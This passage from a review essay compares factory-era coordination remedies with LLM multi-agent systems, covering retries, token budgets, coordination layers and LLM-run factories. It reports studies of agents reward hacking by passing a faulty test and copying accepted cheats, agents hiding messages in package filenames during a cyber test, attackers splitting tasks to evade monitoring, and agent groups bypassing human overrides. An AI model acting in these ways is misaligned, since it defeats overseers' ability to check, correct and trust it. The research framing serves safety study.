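Agyemang and colleagues then switched off parts of the program in the test with 11 agents. Seven agents failed without retries, and nine failed when only the limit on simultaneous requests was left on. Removing only that limit made no difference. Retries therefore mattered more than the limit, contrary to what they had expected. Smaller differences mean little, because the full program lost two agents in the main test and none when they repeated it.

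Agents that retry on their own would have been a harder comparison for HiveMind than agents that give up, but the published tests don't include them. Agyemang and colleagues argue that such agents would all retry at the same moment and overload the service again. This is plausible, since Ezaki and colleagues' rejected agents all moved to the other server together. With a small real model on two different local servers, all ten agents succeeded with or without HiveMind, because those servers already queued requests.

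### Budgets that run out

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a livelock that cost $47,000. Two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed. The system had no budget and no stopping rule.

Their remedy extends the contract net. In Smith's protocol, an award settles which unit does a task. An agent contract also sets how many tokens, calls and rounds the agent may use, and when its time runs out. An agent with a total budget *B* can pass parts of it to other agents, as long as

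*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *B*

A contract is partly advice, since the agent's prompts include its remaining budget. It is also enforced by a separate monitor, which adds up the agent's use after each call and stops the agent when the budget is gone. The monitor can't interrupt a call, because model services report a call's usage only when it ends. In a test with 50 research topics, delegated budgets never added up to more than the total budget, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

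In the main test, one agent wrote programs and another reviewed them. They worked on the same 70 problems with and without a contract.

| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation | about 73,000 | about 3,200 |
| Problems solved | 42 | 37 |

The difference in problems solved could be due to chance. Much of the saving probably came from preventing a few very long runs, since the spread without a contract is twice the average.

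This saving could come from the contract's limit of three rounds of revision instead of six, or from its reminders to the agents about their token budget. Ye and Tan did not test the reminders and the limits separately. The budget itself can't have produced the saving, because it was 50,000 tokens per problem, and the average and spread in the table imply that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000.

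Time limits also leave some tasks unfinished. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, they solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%.

### Rejecting a cheat that others have seen

A program can easily count tokens, but bad work is harder to stop because someone has to recognize it first, and even that may not be enough. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to avoid writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

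Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. An automatic check that relied on the faulty test had marked the cheat as accepted, so a supervisor's mistake helped to spread the cheating.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there still cheated. The table shows how other corrections worked.

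| Correction | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Honest agent's note in the record, cheat marked as accepted | 96% | 93% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat not marked | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat not marked | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents, cheats not marked | 30% | 12% |

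Timing made a large difference. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the chat when the record had not marked the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents imitate an accepted cheat both because its acceptance implies permission and because its code shows them how to pass the test. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission, but Vaid's reviewer left the rejected code where every agent could still read it. Factories take rejected parts off the line, but Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected code would help. Another recommendation is to accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

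Replacing the agent may also reduce cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Using a different model worked better than any correction. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This result covers only one model and one kind of task, and other researchers have found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than a GPT model.

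### Advice, orders and enforced limits

None of these experiments tested one rule in all three forms (advice, an order and an enforced limit), so differences in task and model affect any comparison between the forms. The differences in cost are still large.

| Remedy | Form | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (Kim and colleagues) | Orders | Less than a third of the success per token | 28 turns instead of 7 |
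| Orchestrator and advisor (Yang and Shi) | Orders and advice | 5.5 times as many to draw level at best | At least two model calls per database step instead of one |
| Contracts (Ye and Tan) | Advice and enforced limits | 90% fewer | 1.7 rounds instead of 3 |
| HiveMind (Agyemang and colleagues) | Enforced limits | 48–100% less waste with ten or more agents | Longer runs, under 3 milliseconds of processing per request |
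| Radio arbiter (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang) | Enforced limits | None | At least eight seconds between changes |

The token figure from Kim and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their equal reasoning budgets, unless those budgets exclude messages between agents.

Enforced limits added the least overhead and held regardless of how the agents behaved, except that a single call could overshoot them. But they applied only to things a program can count, such as blocks, requests and tokens, and they protected the shared resource more reliably than they improved the work. Advice can address matters of judgment, such as whether a piece of code is a cheat. It adds little overhead, but in Vaid's experiments its effect ranged from almost nothing to nearly complete, depending on when and where it appeared. Orders from an LLM orchestrator added the most overhead and clearly improved results only in financial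 analysis, where the work divided into separate parts.

DPBench's fixed order for taking forks would allow a more direct comparison. A researcher could suggest the order in a prompt, have an orchestrator command it, or enforce it with a program that refuses every other move, and then count deadlocks and tokens in each case.

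## What the factory remedies assume, and whether LLM agents meet it

A program can enforce the order in which agents take forks only if every attempt to take one goes through that program. This is easy to arrange in DPBench, where an agent has just four possible moves. A coding agent with access to a computer has far more, and some of them may bypass the program. Factory engineers seldom had to state such conditions, because their machines usually met them automatically. Five matter for LLM agents:

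| Condition | Remedies that need it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of messages | Contract net, the P2000+ auction | Bids are comparable only if their numbers mean the same thing |
| Resource needs known in advance | Banker's algorithm, look-ahead along a part's route | The controller has to work out whether every job can still finish |
| Actions that a supervisor can observe and stop | Kumar and Seidman's supervisors, the guard in *OpenRing* | A limit has no effect on an action that the supervisor misses |
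| Units that obey | Fixed orders for claiming machines, overrides | One unit that ignores the rule can block the others |
| A supervisor whose errors are independent of the units' errors | Reviewers and arbiters | A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first |

### How far LLM agents meet the conditions

LLM agents usually write to each other in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary language is inherently ambiguous, and that older agent systems used formal languages to avoid misunderstandings. A designer can require a fixed format and reject any message that doesn't fit it, but a message in the right format can still be wrong. An LLM agent that bids eight minutes may have guessed the number, whereas a factory cell computes its bid from its queue.

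Agents can also find communication channels that nobody gave them. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents left each other messages in the filenames of an internal package manager, a system for distributing software. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing it, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

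LLM agents' resource needs are hard to predict. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents run a simulated factory. One order required at least 18 commands to the machines, but successful runs took from 23 to 292. An operator can enforce a maximum by capping commands or tokens, but this leaves some tasks unfinished. A useful maximum is harder to set for files. If each of 16 coding agents might need to edit any file, each has to declare all of them, and the banker's algorithm would then let only one agent work at a time.

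Anything a program can count is easy to observe, but the purpose of an action is much harder to observe. Anderson recalls a hacking group that split a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. Checking each station's utilization separately misses a virtual station in much the same way.

Obedience can cause trouble if agents obey the wrong party. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents. During the attack, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. A factory machine, by contrast, accepts schedules only from the supervisor its programmer specified.

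Independence matters most when the supervisor is also a language model. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 10% of its tasks, and a reviewer misses 10% of all mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If the reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the agent, it misses all of the agent's mistakes, and the figure is 10%. Copies of one model often make near-identical choices, so Anderson recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally from a different family. Monitors written in ordinary code are even more independent, since a wrong queue count has little to do with an agent's misjudgment.

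### Closed protocols and separate layers

Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that these differences rule out a simple transfer. Classical factory agents had "thin autonomy" because their designer fixed the message types, the negotiation procedure and the objective, and they could choose only within those limits, such as whether to bid. Agents built on language models can have "thick autonomy" because they can change the procedure while they work. For example, one might invent a workaround for a tool that has failed in an unforeseen way, or renegotiate a goal that no longer makes sense. Zhang holds that engineers largely solved the safety problems of the older systems by limiting the protocol, and that this solution "does not transfer" to the newer agents.

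LLM agents are hard to certify because industrial safety standards are written for control logic that engineers can analyze exhaustively, and nobody can do this for an agent that can write anything. Industrial controllers also work in fixed cycles, while a language model's response time has no reliable upper limit.

But Zhang's account of the older systems is too favorable. Kumar and Seidman's machines built up queues that grew without limit, and the Valenciennes shuttles blocked their conveyor, even though both systems used closed protocols. Zhang's own comparison lists deadlock as a characteristic failure of classical systems. The closed protocol let engineers prove which failures could occur, but they still had to find rules to prevent them.

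Some of those proofs also don't depend on how the units make decisions. For example, the proof for the guard in *OpenRing* would still hold if the planner were an LLM agent, as long as vehicles could move only with the guard's permission.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, make the general case for separating coordination from the agents. They would specify seven things without any reference to what goes on inside an agent:

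1. The agents, and the form of their inputs and outputs.
2. Who may send messages to whom.
3. Who makes which decisions.
4. Whether agents act in rounds, in response to messages or independently.
5. How to combine their results.
6. When to stop.
7. What to do if an agent fails, sends malformed output or keeps disagreeing.

Shaw's contract net settled nearly all of these in advance, but the two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill had no rule for when to stop.

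Nechepurenko and Shuvalov concede that LLM agents break three assumptions of the older theory. The same input can produce different outputs, messages may not have the expected form, and meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any of them. A program can check a message's form and ask again if it is wrong. Drift is harder to handle because no simple check detects it and the older theory has no equivalent problem.

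The experiment compared five arrangements on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site. All five used the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and basic prompt. The error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

| Arrangement | Error | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
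| Independent agents, answers averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The betting market's own prices had an error of 0.152. None of the ten pairwise differences between arrangements was statistically significant in the standard tests, although the differences in cost were large. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had also predicted how each arrangement would go wrong, and they count three of the five predictions as upheld, one only partly. They had expected the orchestrator to produce well-calibrated probabilities, but its calibration was the second worst.

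Individual questions show more clearly how a coordination rule can cause an error. One question was whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. Four arrangements produced estimates of 83–87%, while the agents that had to agree started from different estimates and settled on 35%.

The experiment supports the claim that researchers can vary coordination while keeping the agents the same. It can't show whether factory remedies work, because the forecasters had no shared resource to exhaust or lock up. The case for separating coordination from the agents is still convincing for remedies that only restrict moves, since whether an aisle is full doesn't depend on what an agent thinks. Zhang's objection is stronger for remedies that rely on the meaning of a message, such as choosing the best bid.

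### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can resist correction even if every member would accept it alone. Testing agents one at a time, as a developer naturally would, may therefore not show whether the group will accept overrides.

In their model, an agent can act without permission, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much its action is worth. Its estimates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows the true value but sometimes makes the wrong choice, and a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting protects against a harmful action, but the human may also block a useful one. A single agent is willing to wait if

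|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent therefore won't wait if it is very sure of its estimate or expects the human to make many mistakes. When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is 40% of what campaign 1 would have earned alone plus 60% of what campaign 2 would have earned alone. Each cell in the table shows the result agent 1 expects, followed by the result agent 2 expects.

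| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects a slightly better result from waiting (0.49) than from acting (0.48). Agent 2 also prefers waiting when agent 1 is off, so both would pass an individual test. But if both wait, agent 1 can improve its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and after that neither gains by changing. Each agent bypasses the manager because waiting would leave the manager free to run the other campaign alone, and the agent expects that campaign to lose money.

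The margins in this example are small, but the result also holds when agents pass the individual test by wider margins. Applying the same formula to each agent's contribution shows that it is stable for both to act whenever each expects its own campaign to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's to lose the same amount.

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that if the effects of the agents' actions simply add up, a group of any size accepts correction if each member does. Even a small interaction can change this. An agent with an expected contribution of 0.4 would wait on its own, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises that to 0.55, which is over the limit. Machines working on unrelated orders might come close to the additive case, but agents that edit the same program probably don't.

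The result is a reason to be wary of overrides that depend on an agent's cooperation, such as an instruction to ask before acting. If a program blocks every unapproved action, the agents lose the option to act, and waiting becomes the better choice in the table for each agent, whatever the other does. A developer who can't enforce an override should at least test agents in groups.

The model assumes that agents choose at the same moment, without communication or a hierarchy. Communication might help in some cases. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example in which two countries' cyber-defense systems each gain 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and both outcomes are stable. A credible promise to wait would be enough to get both systems to wait. It would not solve the advertising example, where agent 1 gains by acting even if it is certain that agent 2 will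 wait. The proofs concern agents that maximize their expected results, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether LLM agents behave this way.

### When a language model proposes and code decides

Engineers who put language models in charge of machines usually keep conventional control underneath. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe current industrial uses as early and often dependent on predefined workflows. They call for reliable checks before execution because a model's random errors could damage equipment. Zhang cites a survey in which 75% of systems were between laboratory validation and demonstration, and only 9.1% had deployment-related evidence.

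Lim and Kovalenko (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration*, add a language model to a factory in which conventional programs represent the products and machines. When a machine fails, the model scores the others and proposes one to take over. It may also propose new settings, such as a longer reach for a robot. A conventional program then checks the proposal:

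1. Does it have the required form?
2. Does the chosen machine exist?
3. Is every setting within the machine's operating and safety limits?

If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to a set number of times. In a simulated factory, this gave higher throughput than existing methods. But the three checks cover only one machine's settings. A robot whose reach is within limits could still receive more work than it can handle or carry a part to a full buffer, so the design would also need checks for load and deadlock.

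Simulation can test such interactions if its designers included them. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) applies this idea to machines that process flexible material as it passes from one roll to another. Language models propose changes to the controllers, and every change must pass a simulation before it reaches the machine. People oversee the process.

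Other designs leave more to the model. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a manager agent plans production from a list of what each module can do, and agents call fixed functions, such as one that unloads a transport robot. These functions limit what the machines can do, but the requirement that every process begin and end in storage is part of the prompt, so the model may not follow it. Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*, revive the holonic design with supervisor, planner, task and resource holons. Each has a language model for reasoning and a conventional layer that turns its decisions into commands. If all the holons ran on the same model, the supervisor's errors would probably be correlated with the others'. Ashfaq and colleagues illustrate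 the design with a trip by car and air taxi but leave performance tests to future work.

Köhle and colleagues provide the most detailed results. Their simulated factory has six modules around a conveyor and assembles wooden blocks on plates. A conventional program tracks the factory's state and offers the agents only the actions that are physically possible at that moment. For example, an agent can't order an inspection until the plate is in the inspection module. All the agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model. The table shows how often they completed the order in ten runs per challenge.

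| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary challenges, average | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| One module has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A module reports placing blocks but doesn't | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate but doesn't | 100% | 50% | 40% |

The agents often worked around faults that no alarm had reported, without a programmed procedure. ADACOR responds to a breakdown when the failed machine's own holon detects it, so it might never respond to such a fault. A guard that relies on false reports could also treat a full stretch of conveyor as empty. In these cases, the open-ended reasoning that worries Zhang is an advantage.

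The filter did not prevent livelock, because a series of possible actions can still make no progress. With the defective blocks, the orchestrator kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly module. Even its two successful runs took 258 and 292 commands. A simple rule, such as changing modules after three failed inspections, might have ended the loop.

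Köhle and colleagues did not run the agents without the filter or compare them with a conventional controller, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The challenges also involved at most two orders at a time, which left little opportunity for congestion or deadlock.

Slow responses limit what a language model can control directly. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes an agent that sets the power of two heaters. Its simulated version paused the heaters for a fixed 30-second planning interval to allow for the model's response time. A real furnace would keep heating, and acting on old readings can start oscillation. Conventional controllers therefore have to run fast control loops, while a model might choose the target temperature.

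Köhle and colleagues suggest taking the model out of live control. The model would instead write a program for each order and test it in simulation, and an engineer would approve the program before it ran on real machines. This would meet most of the conditions the factory remedies assume, because the commands and the resources they need would be fixed before production began. The agents would also lose much of their ability to deal with unexpected faults, since a program written in advance can respond only to problems that a person or the model had anticipated.
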